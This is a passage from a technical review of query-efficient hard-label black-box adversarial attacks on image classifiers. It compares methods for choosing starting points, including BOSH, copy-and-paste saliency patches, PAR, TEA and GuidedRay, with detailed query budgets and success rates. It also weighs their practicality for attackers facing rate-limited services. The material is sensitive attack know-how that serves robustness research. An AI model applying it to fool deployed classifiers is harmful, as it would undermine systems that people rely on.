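| BOSH | 50 | 0.88 | 71% | 409,841 |
| BOSH | 100 | 0.87 | 71% | 829,865 |

Successive halving nearly matched 30 full runs, with a mean of 0.99 against 0.98, using about a fifth of the queries. On MNIST the first cut comes at 3,500 queries per direction, about a seventh of an average full run. (The paper gives the unit as iterations, but it must be queries, because 3,500 iterations of Sign-OPT would far exceed the limit of 40,000 queries per direction.) At that first cut, the boundary distances already separate the promising starts from the others well enough to keep most of the benefit of the larger pool.

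Resampling added 91,000 queries and lowered the mean from 0.99 to 0.91. Independent starts took 100 full runs and ten times as many queries to get the same result. Xiao and colleagues observed that the best final direction usually came from resampling, not from the original pool, and that resampling made the final perturbation depend less on the number of starting directions. Choosing among starting points therefore accounts for roughly half of BOSH's gain over a single run, and the other half comes from making new directions midway.

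With 30 starts, BOSH also lowered Sign-OPT's mean perturbation from 0.14 to 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.43 to 1.18 on ImageNet. Both means are smaller than those of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack in the same tests (0.12 and 1.53). When Xiao and colleagues used BOSH with the Boundary Attack and OPT, the perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell by 12% to 21%, again for roughly ten times the queries of a single run.

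The gains were larger on gradient-boosted tree models, which have more local minima. When applied to the OPT attack on MNIST, BOSH reduced the mean perturbation by 24% on a tree model, compared with 13% on a neural network. On a tree model for HIGGS, a physics dataset, the reduction was 39%. This is good evidence that local minima explain the gains, since comparing several searches should help most where a single search is most likely to get stuck.

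### How far to trust an early distance

Choosing the closest image or the shortest boundary distance relies on the initial distance to predict the final result. Successive halving tests that prediction by refining every candidate before dropping any. Best of K is the special case of successive halving with no refinement before the cut and only one candidate kept.

Xiao and colleagues warn that if the interval is too short, the method throws away some paths that would have ended well, and if it is too long, the method wastes queries. They tuned the interval on a subset of images and found that the best value tends to be the same for images from the same dataset. An attacker would also have to spend queries on this tuning. The warning implies that initial distances rank starting points less reliably than distances after some refinement, although Xiao and colleagues don't report how much worse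 the result gets as the interval shrinks.

BOSH needs more queries than most attackers can make. On ImageNet, its first interval is 6,000 queries per direction, so a pool of 30 directions takes 180,000 queries before any are discarded. That is nine times the largest query budget in the CGBA experiments. Researchers who test their own model and want the smallest perturbation they can find could realistically make that many queries, but someone attacking a paid service with a rate limit could not.

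A smaller pool would use fewer queries, but the best start would still have to make up for the queries spent finding it. When CGBA-H has 15,000 queries instead of 20,000, its median targeted perturbation on ResNet-50 is 5.6 instead of 4.0. An attacker who spends 5,000 of 20,000 queries on discarded starts therefore needs the remaining start to end up 29% better than a typical one to break even. On MNIST, the best of 100 full runs was only 15% better than a single run. The gain may be larger for targeted attacks, since Vo and colleagues found large differences between starting images in difficult cases, but Xiao and colleagues tested BOSH only on untargeted attacks. Testing 50 reference images with single queries takes about 110 queries, or 0.6% of the 20,000, so the attacker loses very little if the shortest boundary distance is a poor guide to the best start.

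## Building a starting point from parts of target-class images

Even a well-chosen reference image differs from the source image more than necessary. Only part of a photograph determines its label, but every pixel that differs from the source adds to the perturbation. An attacker who uses only the parts that produce the target label can start much closer to the source.

### How much of an image the classifier needs

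In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) searched for small sets of pixels that keep an image's top label when a constant value replaces all the others. They tested 15 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images. On average, the sets covered about 24% of the image for Inception-v3, 13% to 14% for three versions of ResNet-152, and 5% to 8% for the newer ConvNeXt and EVA models. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used a different search and found that Inception-v3 needs an average of 9% of an image to give its label with 90% confidence. Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest set, so fewer pixels may be enough.

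If two photographs differ by about the same amount everywhere, copying a fraction f of the pixels from the first into the second changes the second by √f times the ℓ2 distance between them. That is 49% of the distance for f = 24% and 30% for f = 9%. Binary search towards a whole reference image also shortens the distance, but it fades all of the reference image's pixels in the same proportion, including the ones that determine the label.

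These percentages are optimistic for an attacker, because a constant fill contains no competing object, whereas in an attack the remaining pixels show the source image. Classifiers can be very sensitive to what surrounds a sufficient set. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which a network labels both a photograph and a subset of its pixels "ladybug", but adding 20 more pixels from the photograph to the subset changes the label to a young newt. An attacker therefore has to test each piece on the source image.

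### Two criteria for a good start

Diehl and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a starting point should be close to the source image and differ from it in only a small region, so that the attack only has to refine that region. For a 299 × 299 image, a patch covering 5% of the area reduces the number of pixel values to refine from 268,203 to about 13,400.

The second criterion came from *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018), which added a regional mask to the Boundary Attack. At each iteration, the attack computes how much each pixel value differs from the source image, multiplies its random sideways step by those differences, and rescales the step to its original length. Where the two images already agree, the mask is zero, so the attack avoids changes it would later have to undo. In targeted attacks that started from the closest whole image and used low-frequency noise, the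 mask raised the success rate within 15,000 queries from 57% to 80% and cut the median number of queries from 10,826 to 5,485. Brunner and colleagues found it especially effective for a snowplough and a retriever photographed against similar backgrounds.

A smaller region does not help by itself. Take the flat boundary from earlier, at distance δ from the source image, and suppose the attack may change only m of the n pixel values. Write s² for the share of the boundary normal's squared length that falls on those m values. A random direction within the region typically has a cosine of s/√m with the normal, compared with 1/√n for a random direction over the whole image. The improvement is therefore

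s × √(n/m).

If the region covers 5% of the image and holds 5% of the normal's squared length, this equals 1 and the attacker gains nothing. If it holds half, random directions are 3.2 times better aligned with the normal, but the smallest perturbation available within the region, δ/s, is 41% larger than δ. An attacker should therefore choose a region to which the classifier is particularly sensitive, and even then accepts a larger minimum perturbation in exchange for speed.

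### The copy-and-paste method

Diehl and colleagues look for that region with a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much it matters to a model's label. They compute the map on a surrogate model, in this case an Inception-ResNet trained on ImageNet. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute saliency maps for several images of the target class.
2. Smooth and amplify each map heavily, so that scattered high-scoring pixels merge into solid patches.
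3. Cut out the patches, scale and place them at random, and blend them into the source image. Make 50 such candidates.
4. Rank the candidates by their distance from the source image.
5. Query them in that order and keep the first one that the attacked classifier assigns to the target class.

Small patches and patches that resemble what they cover rank first, so the first candidate to succeed is the closest valid start among the 50, and the more distant candidates need no queries. Diehl and colleagues typically found it within 10 queries. If all 50 fail, they suggest trying larger patches or returning to whole images, but they found a valid start for every source image in their test.

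The smoothing is meant to make the patches work on models other than the surrogate, which raw pixel sets might not do. Carter and colleagues used one ResNet-18 network to rank the pixels in CIFAR-10 images and kept only the most informative 5%. That network still classified 94.8% of the reduced images correctly, but a second ResNet-18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of those reduced images correctly. A solid patch containing a lion's face should be less specific to one network than scattered pixels are.

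The test does not show how far this extends, because the surrogate and the attacked Inception-v3 are closely related. A less similar surrogate might pick less useful regions. Kelly and colleagues found that for one photograph of a seashell, a ResNet-152 relied on a completely different part of the image from the other models they compared. Diehl and colleagues note that any other way of cutting out the object could replace the saliency map and remove the need for a surrogate.

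### Results on ImageNet

Diehl and colleagues compared these starts with the closest-image baseline from the previous section, using the same 1,000 images and the same success threshold. An attack succeeded if its ℓ2 perturbation was below 25.89. All runs used Brunner and colleagues' attack with the regional mask and low-frequency noise. The query counts include the queries used to find the start.

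| Queries | Closest image | Copy and paste | Copy and paste, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 29% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 38% | 49% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 63% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 46% | 75% | 86% |
| 15,000 | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Median queries to success | 5,485 | 1,541 | 1,028 |

Changing only the start reduced the median by 72%. The reduction to 1,028 is less informative about starting points, because Diehl and colleagues adjusted the attack's settings to suit the pasted starts and did not report results for a similarly tuned attack starting from the closest image.

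Copy-and-paste starts are both closer and more localised than whole images, so the test can't separate the effects of closeness and localisation. Running the attack from the same pasted starts without the regional mask would have helped. The mask's benefit for whole-image starts suggests that localisation contributes something, but some starts were already so close that no search could have improved them much.

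### The visible-patch objection

Diehl and colleagues raise the most serious objection to their own result, that an image in which a person can see both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial. Some of their starting points were below the success threshold before any refinement, including one with a garter snake that took a single query. They suggest that future tests use multi-object detection, or at least consider several of the classifier's top labels.

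The threshold makes this kind of success easy. Brunner and colleagues chose it to match a shift of 0.05 in every pixel value, a limit that other attacks used for the ℓ∞ norm. Such a change is fairly faint when it covers the whole image, but a patch concentrates the same ℓ2 size in one place. Suppose a pasted object differs from the pixels it covers by 0.3 per value (root mean square). It stays below the threshold as long as it covers less than

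(0.05/0.3)² = 1/36

of the image. That is a square about 50 pixels wide in a 299-pixel picture, which anyone would notice.

The 29% success rate at 500 queries therefore includes an unknown number of images with an obvious second object. The loophole helps whole-image starts less because their perturbations usually cover more of the picture. The fall in the median from 5,485 to 1,541 does not show that reaching an invisible perturbation takes 72% fewer queries.

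Pasted patches may still be good starting points. Diehl and colleagues show examples in which fewer than 1,000 queries made the patch virtually imperceptible, and they report an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.47 for one result. Even if that change were confined to a twentieth of the image, it would average only about 3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. But these examples were selected, and a success rate at a much smaller threshold would be better evidence.

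The objection doesn't apply to patch attacks, which allow a visible change as long as it covers a small area. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced DevoPatch, a hard-label patch attack. It copies a rectangle from a target-class image into the same position in the source image and looks for the smallest rectangle that gives the target label. Two corner points define each rectangle, so the search covers only four whole numbers and needs no surrogate. Because DevoPatch minimises the patch's area, a large pasted object is a poor result even if it blends in well.

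### Removing the parts that don't matter

An attacker can instead start from a full perturbation and remove the parts that aren't needed to keep the label wrong. Shi, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, did this for untargeted attacks that start from random noise. Their method, PAR, divides the image into large squares and restores the original pixels in the square with the most noise. If the label is still wrong, the square stays clean. Otherwise, PAR puts the noise back. Once it has tried every square that still contains noise, it halves the size of the squares and repeats.

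Another attack can start from the result. On a ResNet-18 and Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 images), a PAR start lowered HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 perturbation from 0.96 to 0.40 with the same total number of queries. It made almost no difference to SurFree, which follows semicircular paths without estimating the boundary's normal (0.143 without PAR and 0.140 with it). PAR thus helped most when the attack made slow progress by itself.

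*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) introduced a similar method for targeted attacks, the Targeted Edge-Informed Attack (TEA). TEA starts with a whole image of the target class and replaces as much of it as possible with the source image, while protecting the target image's edges.

### How TEA uses edges

TEA finds the edges with the Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel. It keeps the pixels where the change falls between two thresholds, blurs the result and rescales it into a mask M. M is near 1 along edges and falls gradually to 0 in smooth areas.

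In the first stage, TEA moves the whole image x′ towards the source image x:

x′ ← x′ + α·(1 − M)·(x − x′),

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose a pixel value is 0.9 in the target image and 0.1 in the source, and α is 0.2. In a smooth area (M = 0), the value falls to 0.74. On an edge with M = 0.9, it falls only to 0.884. TEA queries the classifier after each step, increases the step by 10% if the target label remains, and ends the stage at the first failure. In one example, where a picture of a bee-eater moves towards one of a spoonbill, this stage removed about 20% of the distance in 15 queries.

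In the second stage, TEA picks a random place where the two images still differ strongly and moves a square patch there towards the source, again sparing the edges. The change is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades towards its border, so the patch doesn't create new edges. TEA keeps the change if the image is still classified as the target class. The stage ends after 25 failures in a row, and CGBA-H then refines the image.

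The method assumes that the target label depends more on edges than on the areas between them. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. When they smoothed away texture but kept most edges, a ResNet-50 with standard training retained 80% of its accuracy. When they cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shapes, it retained only 28%. Newer models depended less on local shape. After shuffling, a ResNet-50 with modern training retained 62% and a ConvNeXtV2 retained 65%.

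Their test smoothed the areas between edges without adding anything, whereas TEA fills them with another photograph. TEA can still work if its assumption is partly wrong, because it checks every move with a query. A useless mask would slow it down but could not cause it to lose the target label. Swaminathan and Akgün's main comparisons do not include TEA without the mask, so it is unclear how much the edges contribute. PAR made rapid progress by changing patches without any edge information, and much of TEA's gain may also come from changing patches.

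### TEA with small and large budgets

Swaminathan and Akgün tested TEA on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images at 224 × 224, with four classifiers. On ResNet-50, its median ℓ2 perturbation was 73.2 after 100 queries, 59.7 after 200, 46.8 after 500 and 45.6 after 602, the average query count at which it switched to CGBA-H. TEA needed an average of 251 queries across the four classifiers to remove 60% of the distance between the target and source images. The next fastest method, the Adaptive History-driven Attack (AHA), needed 845. AHA adjusts its search based on which earlier moves succeeded.

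The hand-over comes at about the right time. Over its last hundred queries TEA removed about 0.012 per query, close to the 0.013 per query that CGBA-H achieves on its own between 1,000 and 2,500 queries. These are the medians on ResNet-50 for larger budgets:

| Queries | CGBA-H alone | AHA | TEA, then CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.8 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| 2,500 | 39.7 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| 5,000 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 18.3 |
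| 10,000 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| 20,000 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.0 |

(In the paper's table for budgets up to about 600 queries, the columns for the other attacks change order between rows, so this comparison starts at 1,000. It also leaves out HopSkipJump, whose median was still 79.6 after 20,000 queries. Vo and colleagues measured a mean of 11.9 for it on ImageNet after 25,000, so Swaminathan and Akgün's version probably had a fault.)

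By interpolation, CGBA-H alone needs about 2,400 queries to reach 41.1, so the TEA start saves roughly 1,400. Both versions then need about 1,500 more queries to reach 30, so the TEA start seems about as good for CGBA-H as an ordinary boundary point at the same distance. By 20,000 queries the difference has almost disappeared. On the vision transformer, CGBA-H with the TEA start finished slightly behind, at 5.0 compared with 4.6 for CGBA-H alone and 4.3 for CGBA, although Swaminathan and Akgün write that their combination consistently matches or surpasses the best existing attacks.

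TEA's lead over CGBA-H at 1,000 queries was also smaller on the transformer, where its median was 22% lower, than on ResNet-50, where it was 30% lower. A smaller lead would be expected if newer architectures rely less on local shape, but comparing two models can't establish that they do.

Swaminathan and Akgün gave every attack a single target image per source, but an attacker with more images can make the same progress with fewer queries when the budget is very small. On ResNet-50, Reza and colleagues' selection from 50 target-class directions reached a distance of about 55 after some 130 queries, while TEA's median distance took about 270 queries to fall that far. If CGBA-H continued from 55 at its usual rate, it would reach the high 40s after 600 queries, not far behind TEA. This is only a rough comparison because the two experiments used different image pairs. An attacker could also combine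 the methods by picking the best of 50 images and then running TEA on it.

### What each start leaves to refinement

Copy-and-paste needs several target-class images and a surrogate, or some other way to find the object in them. Because it assumes that a patch keeps its label on a new background, it usually needs no more than 10 queries, but it can fail outright. TEA needs one target-class image and no surrogate. It starts with an adversarial image and rejects any change that loses the target label, so it always has a valid one, but it uses about 600 queries.

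The two methods also produce different starting images. Copy-and-paste leaves most of the picture identical to the source, and refinement has to fade one conspicuous patch. Attacks with a regional mask suit this start, because adding noise across the whole image would disturb pixels that already match the source. TEA leaves traces of the target image, especially its edges, over much of the picture. An ℓ2 perturbation of 45.6 at 224 × 224 averages 0.12 per pixel value, or 30 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so it is plainly visible and most of the refinement remains to be done.

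The threshold in the copy-and-paste test, 0.05 per pixel value, corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 19.4 at 224 × 224. By interpolation, the median distance for TEA followed by CGBA-H reaches this threshold after about 4,700 queries, about 25% fewer than the 6,300 for CGBA-H alone. Copy-and-paste saved 72% over the closest image at the same average perturbation size. The two tests used different classifiers and refinement methods, the copy-and-paste surrogate was closely related to the attacked model, and the threshold favors patches, so the gap does not show that copy-and-paste is three times as effective. It does suggest that a good surrogate helps, and that an attacker without one should expect a smaller saving.

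## Screening directions towards a target class with single queries

The straight line from the source image to a reference image in the target class is certain to reach that class. An ℓ∞ attack that searches only sign directions instead follows a line along which every pixel value moves by the same amount, and this line may never reach the target class. *GuidedRay*, from September 2026, identifies this as a major bottleneck for targeted attacks in the sign space. To address it, *GuidedRay* generates many candidate directions and tests each with one query.

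### Why attacks use sign directions

Sign directions are motivated by how a classifier behaves close to the source image, where its scores change almost linearly with the pixel values. If each value may move by at most ε, a linear function changes most when every value moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. The best perturbation then lies at a corner of the cube of allowed changes. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) uses this argument to restrict a score-based attack to the corners. It also reports that most of the changes made to CIFAR-10 images by projected gradient descent, a white-box attack that may use any point in the cube, were at +ε or −ε.

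Chen and Gu built RayS on the same idea, which reduces the search to 2ⁿ directions. But a targeted attack starts with a large perturbation. If the pixel values of two images were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their root-mean-square difference would be 0.41. There is little reason to expect a classifier to behave linearly over that distance.

### What the signs leave out

To turn a reference image x₀ into a sign direction, the attacker subtracts the source image x and keeps only the signs:

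d = sign(x₀ − x), with +1 wherever the two values are equal.

A value that differs by 0.01 then moves as far as one that differs by 0.9. Anderson and Berg (2017), in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*, calculated that the angle between a vector of normally distributed random entries and the vector of their signs approaches arccos √(2/π), about 37°, as the dimension n grows. They call this angle very small because two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. It is large for an attacker, though, because a ray 37° off the direction to a reference image at ℓ2 distance ρ comes no closer to that image than 0.60ρ.

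Images with matching backgrounds do worse, because the attack also changes the values that already agree. The cosine of the angle is the mean absolute difference between the images divided by their root-mean-square difference. If half of the values are identical and the other differences are normally distributed, the cosine falls from 0.80 to 0.56 and the angle grows to 56°. The masked attack of Brunner and colleagues, by contrast, benefited from similar backgrounds.

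The ℓ∞ version of HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, avoids the problem because its clipping never moves a pixel value past the corresponding value in the reference image. At its widest, the clipping band leaves the reference image unchanged, so the result is certain to have the target label.

### How often a ray reaches the target class

*GuidedRay* directly measures the feasibility of sign directions on 5,000 correctly classified source images per dataset, each with a random target class. For each source image, it takes one sign direction from a random image of the target class and another from a random image of a different class. It tries 200 strengths between 0 and 1 along each direction, clipping the pixel values to the valid range. A direction counts as feasible if any of the 200 resulting images gets the target label.

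| Dataset | Feasible, non-target reference | Feasible, target reference |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The rates for non-target references fall mainly because there are more classes to hit. On CIFAR-10, a ray has a 21.5% chance of meeting any particular one of the nine wrong classes, so it passes through about two of them on average. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about five of 999. A ray crosses only a handful of classes even when there are many, so an uninformed direction rarely meets the target class.

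Using an image of the target class as the reference raises the chance that a direction reaches that class by a factor of 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and about 19 on ImageNet. Even so, nine out of ten reference directions on ImageNet fail to reach it. One reason may be that little of the reference image survives clipping. By strength 1, clipping has set every pixel value to 1 where the reference image was brighter than the source and 0 where it was darker.

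### The one-query test

GuidedRay looks for a feasible direction as follows:

1. Pick one of the available reference images and alter it with a randomly chosen operation: Gaussian noise, rotation by any angle, cropping followed by resizing, or a change of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
2. Convert the altered copy x* into the direction d = sign(x* − x).
3. Query the single point x + r·d, where r = ‖x* − x‖₂/√n.
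4. If the point has the target label, accept d, find its boundary distance by binary search between 0 and r, and begin refinement. Otherwise discard d and return to step 1.
5. After N failures, fall back on the direction of all +1s.

Every sign direction has an ℓ2 length of √n, so r is the root-mean-square difference between the altered copy and the source image. The queried point is as far from the source as the copy is, but its change is spread evenly over all pixel values. The attack never queries the copy, so the copy doesn't need to have the target label.

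Take an image with four pixel values, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and an altered copy x* = (0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4). The differences are (0.6, −0.1, −0.2, 0), so d = (+1, −1, −1, +1). The ℓ2 distance is √0.41 ≈ 0.64, which makes r = 0.64/√4 = 0.32, and the attack queries

(0.52, 0.18, 0.58, 0.72).

The first value has moved about halfway to the copy. The second has moved three times too far, and the fourth has moved by 0.32 although it already matched.

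Whether the query succeeds depends on what the classifier responds to. Each of these rules would give x* the target label and x a different one:

| Condition for the target label | Where the ray meets it | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| First value at least 0.2 above the second | From r = 0.25 | Accepted |
| First value at least 0.55 | From r = 0.35 | Rejected, though feasible |
| First value at least 0.6 and fourth at most 0.5 | Nowhere | Rejected |

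Under the top rule, binary search between 0 and 0.32 returns an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.25. From the same copy, HopSkipJump's clipping would reach the boundary only at 0.40, because it never takes the second value below 0.4. So a sign direction that works can be a better starting point than the reference image it came from.

The test resembles the fast check in RayS, but GuidedRay has no best distance at this stage, so it uses the distance of the altered copy. GuidedRay also keeps the first direction that passes, whereas Reza and colleagues keep the closest of 50. It then leaves all further improvement to Ray Search, the block-flipping refinement from RayS. Chen and Gu prove only that a basic version of this search, given enough queries, ends at a direction that no single sign flip improves. The final perturbation can therefore still depend on the starting direction.

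The fallback to the all-+1s direction hardly matters in the targeted experiments, because N equals the whole query budget and no queries are left when the attack would use it. That direction also contains no information about the target class. An attacker who wanted to stop screening earlier would do better to fall back on the reference image, which is certain to be a valid start, and refine it with HopSkipJump.

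### Why the candidates should differ

Altering a reference image helps only if the new direction can succeed where the old one failed. *GuidedRay* tests this on CIFAR-10 in 100 trials, each with 200 candidate directions. The candidates come from adding noise to a reference image, mixing it with another image of the target class, or replacing it with another such image. *GuidedRay* keeps only the candidates that the classifier still assigns to the target class, then groups them by the share of signs that differ from the original direction.

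| Group | Signs changed | Average cosine between directions | Feasible directions | Sets with a feasible direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least changed | 3% | 0.91 | 38% | 73% |
| Middle | 26% | 0.50 | 39% | 92% |
| Most changed | 43% | 0.32 | 40% | 98% |

The individual directions are hardly better in the most changed group, but the sets are better because similar directions tend to succeed or fail together. If 20 directions each had an independent 38% chance of success, all of them would fail in about one of every 15,000 trials, but in the least changed group all 20 failed in 27% of trials.

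Two unrelated sign directions differ in half of their signs, so the most changed candidates had little in common with the original direction. Many were probably other photographs of the target class. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of having more reference images. Variety also isn't enough for every pair of source image and target class, since the most varied sets contained a feasible direction in only 50% of trials on CIFAR-100 and 55% on ImageNet.

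RayS does badly in targeted attacks partly because its search directions vary too little. Until its first success, it keeps testing the all-+1s direction with one block of signs flipped. In the code that Chen and Gu released, these queries use such a large strength that every pixel value becomes 1, except in the flipped block, where it becomes 0. As the blocks shrink, RayS repeatedly queries almost the same white image. The average cosine between its first 200 directions is 0.85. In the ImageNet trials, it never found a feasible targeted direction within 10,000 queries.

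### What the screening contributes

The table shows how often each method found a feasible direction within 10,000 queries.

| Dataset | RayS | GuidedRay, 1 reference image | GuidedRay, 10 reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.6% | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.5% | 41.2% | 61.3% |
| ImageNet | 0% | 42.0% | 75.1% |

For ImageNet with one reference image, *GuidedRay* reports an average of 6,264 queries for this stage, counting each failure as 10,000. Excluding failures, the average is about 1,100. Successful searches therefore tend to finish fairly early, and an attacker who has found nothing after several thousand queries should probably try something else.

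On ImageNet, the main difficulty was finding a feasible direction. With one reference image, 42.0% of attacks found one within 10,000 queries, and 40.2% succeeded within 5,000. Little refinement was needed because the ℓ∞ threshold was 0.2, or 51 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, which allows a plainly visible change. On CIFAR-100, where the threshold was 0.03, 41.2% found a direction and 30.4% succeeded.

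One reference direction without screening is not enough. *GuidedRay* compares its full attack with RayS-T, which starts RayS from the sign direction of a reference image instead of all +1s. On CIFAR-100, the only dataset in this comparison, RayS succeeded in 3.0% of trials at 5,000 queries and GuidedRay in 30.4%. RayS-T did modestly better than RayS and much worse than GuidedRay. The scan had found only 12% of such directions feasible, so a large improvement was unlikely.

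The comparison is a little unfair to the single direction, though, because Ray Search flips a block before its first query, and its first block is the whole image. As described, RayS-T therefore first tests the opposite of the reference direction. A version that first queried the unaltered direction at strength r would show more clearly how much the extra candidates add.

Another ablation keeps the screening but replaces Ray Search with a simpler method, which flips a run of signs with a random start and length and keeps the change if the boundary gets closer. These are the success rates:

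| Dataset and queries | RayS | Screening, random flips | Screening, Ray Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 5.2% | 5.5% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 38.9% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 0% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 | 3.0% | 23.2% | 30.4% |

At 5,000 queries, most of the gain over RayS remains when the refinement method is changed, so that part comes from the screening. At 500 queries on CIFAR-10, almost none of the gain remains. On a small budget, finding a feasible direction helps little if the attack then needs too many queries to bring the perturbation below the threshold.

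### More reference images

All of these comparisons except the last column of the search table give GuidedRay one reference image. More images raise its success rate at 5,000 queries:

| Reference images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 89.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% |
| 5 | 90.8% | 40.8% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| 30 | – | – | 77.4% |
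| 50 | – | 49.1% | – |

On ImageNet, the first two additional images account for nearly half of the gain. With 30 images, 36.2% of attacks succeeded within 500 queries, almost as many as with one image and 5,000 queries. The gain is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where one image already leads to a feasible direction in nine trials out of ten. At 500 queries, ten images did no better there than three, with success rates of 15.3% and 17.1%.

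The 77.4% is not directly comparable to the results of other attacks in the same paper, such as HopSkipJump's 35.5% success rate on ImageNet at 5,000 queries, because those attacks had only one reference image each. An attacker with 30 images could also improve the starting point for those attacks by choosing the image with the shortest boundary distance.

An attacker with only one image has to rely on altering it. Of the four operations used alone, colour changes worked best on all three datasets, possibly because they leave shapes in place, whereas rotation and cropping move them. A random mixture of all four did best on ImageNet and was competitive on the other two datasets, so GuidedRay uses the mixture by default.

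### Two acceptance rates that don't fit together

*GuidedRay* also reports how often the one-query test accepts the direction of an unaltered reference image, again for 5,000 pairs per dataset. These rates conflict with those from the scan of 200 strengths.

| Dataset | Feasible in the scan | Accepted by the one-query test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9% | 37.9% |
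| ImageNet | 10.1% | 47.2% |

A direction that passes the test has the target label at strength r, so it is feasible. The test can miss feasible directions, but the share of directions that pass can't exceed the share that are feasible. Chance doesn't explain the discrepancy, because with 5,000 pairs the standard error of each rate is below one percentage point. The scan isn't too coarse either, because its strengths are about 0.005 apart and it therefore queried a point very close to the one in the test. It would have to miss the target class there for most of the accepted ImageNet directions.

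Clipping is the most obvious possible explanation, since the scan clips pixel values to the valid range and the formula for the test does not. With independent, uniform pixel values and r = 0.41, a sixth of the values would fall outside the valid range at the test point. But clipping always moves such values closer to the reference image, whose own values lie between 0 and 1, so it is hard to see why it would remove the target label from more than three-quarters of the accepted ImageNet directions. Clipping could still be the cause, because classifiers can behave strangely on values outside the range they were trained on.

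The missing clip may also be just a matter of notation. Chen and Gu leave it out of their formulas too, but their code clips every query, and a footnote explains that they treat clipping as part of the model. If GuidedRay follows the same convention, the test and the scan used the same kind of image, and clipping doesn't explain the conflict. The paper doesn't mention it, so it gives no way to tell whether GuidedRay clips its queries.

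Its other results fit the scan better. A mild alteration barely changes a reference direction, so if 47% of unaltered directions passed at the first attempt, a search through up to 10,000 altered copies should succeed in at least about 47% of ImageNet trials. But with one reference image, the search succeeded in only 42%. Until someone runs the test and the scan on the same pairs of images, 10% is the safer estimate of how many reference directions on ImageNet can reach the target class.

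## Starting directions for untargeted attacks from image statistics

Untargeted attacks can start from random noise, but an attacker who knows something about how classifiers generally respond to images can guess a better starting direction before making any queries.

Attacks have long used low frequencies, which are gradual changes across the image rather than fine detail. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduces a score-based attack, cites an earlier finding that random noise is more often adversarial when it contains only low frequencies. In the hard-label setting, *QEBA* (2020) draws its random perturbations from low frequencies, and *SurFree* (2020) shapes its random directions to match the strength of each frequency in the source image. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) uses low frequencies to find the starting direction.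 It chooses among several random low-frequency directions by their distance to the decision boundary, as Sign-OPT does with unrestricted random directions. Measuring that distance takes queries for every candidate.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, introduce DPAttack, which builds its first direction from the source image's frequency statistics without any queries. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who introduced qFool.)

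### Frequency bands and sensitivity

The discrete cosine transform rewrites a row of w pixel values as a weighted sum of cosine waves. Wave j has height cos((i + ½)jπ/w) at position i, with both i and j counted from 0. Wave 0 is constant, so its weight reflects the average brightness, and waves with larger j oscillate faster. For a w × w block of pixels, the transform multiplies each horizontal wave by each vertical one, which gives w² patterns.

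The block version cuts the image into w × w blocks and transforms each separately, as JPEG compression does. DPAttack first converts the red, green and blue values into one channel for brightness (luminance) and two for colour (chrominance). A frequency band is one pattern in one channel. With w = 8, a 224 × 224 image has 784 blocks and 192 bands.

To find the sensitive bands, Liu and colleagues added noise to one band at a time in 1,000 ImageNet images, scaled the noise to the maximum allowed perturbation, and recorded the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. Sensitivity fell unevenly from low to high frequencies, as did the bands' block-to-block variation in the unaltered images. On ViT-B-32, a vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation across the 64 bands of a channel was 0.81 for luminance, and 0.93 and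 0.88 for the chrominance channels.

Other models fit less well. On an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, the correlation was about 0.7 for luminance but −0.41 for one chrominance channel. Liu and colleagues give this exception little weight because all their models were much less sensitive to chrominance than to luminance. By the same reasoning, the result for ResNet-50 is more worrying, because its correlations were 0.91 and 0.96 for chrominance but only 0.03 for luminance, indistinguishable from zero. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the correlation on ResNet-50 as strong.

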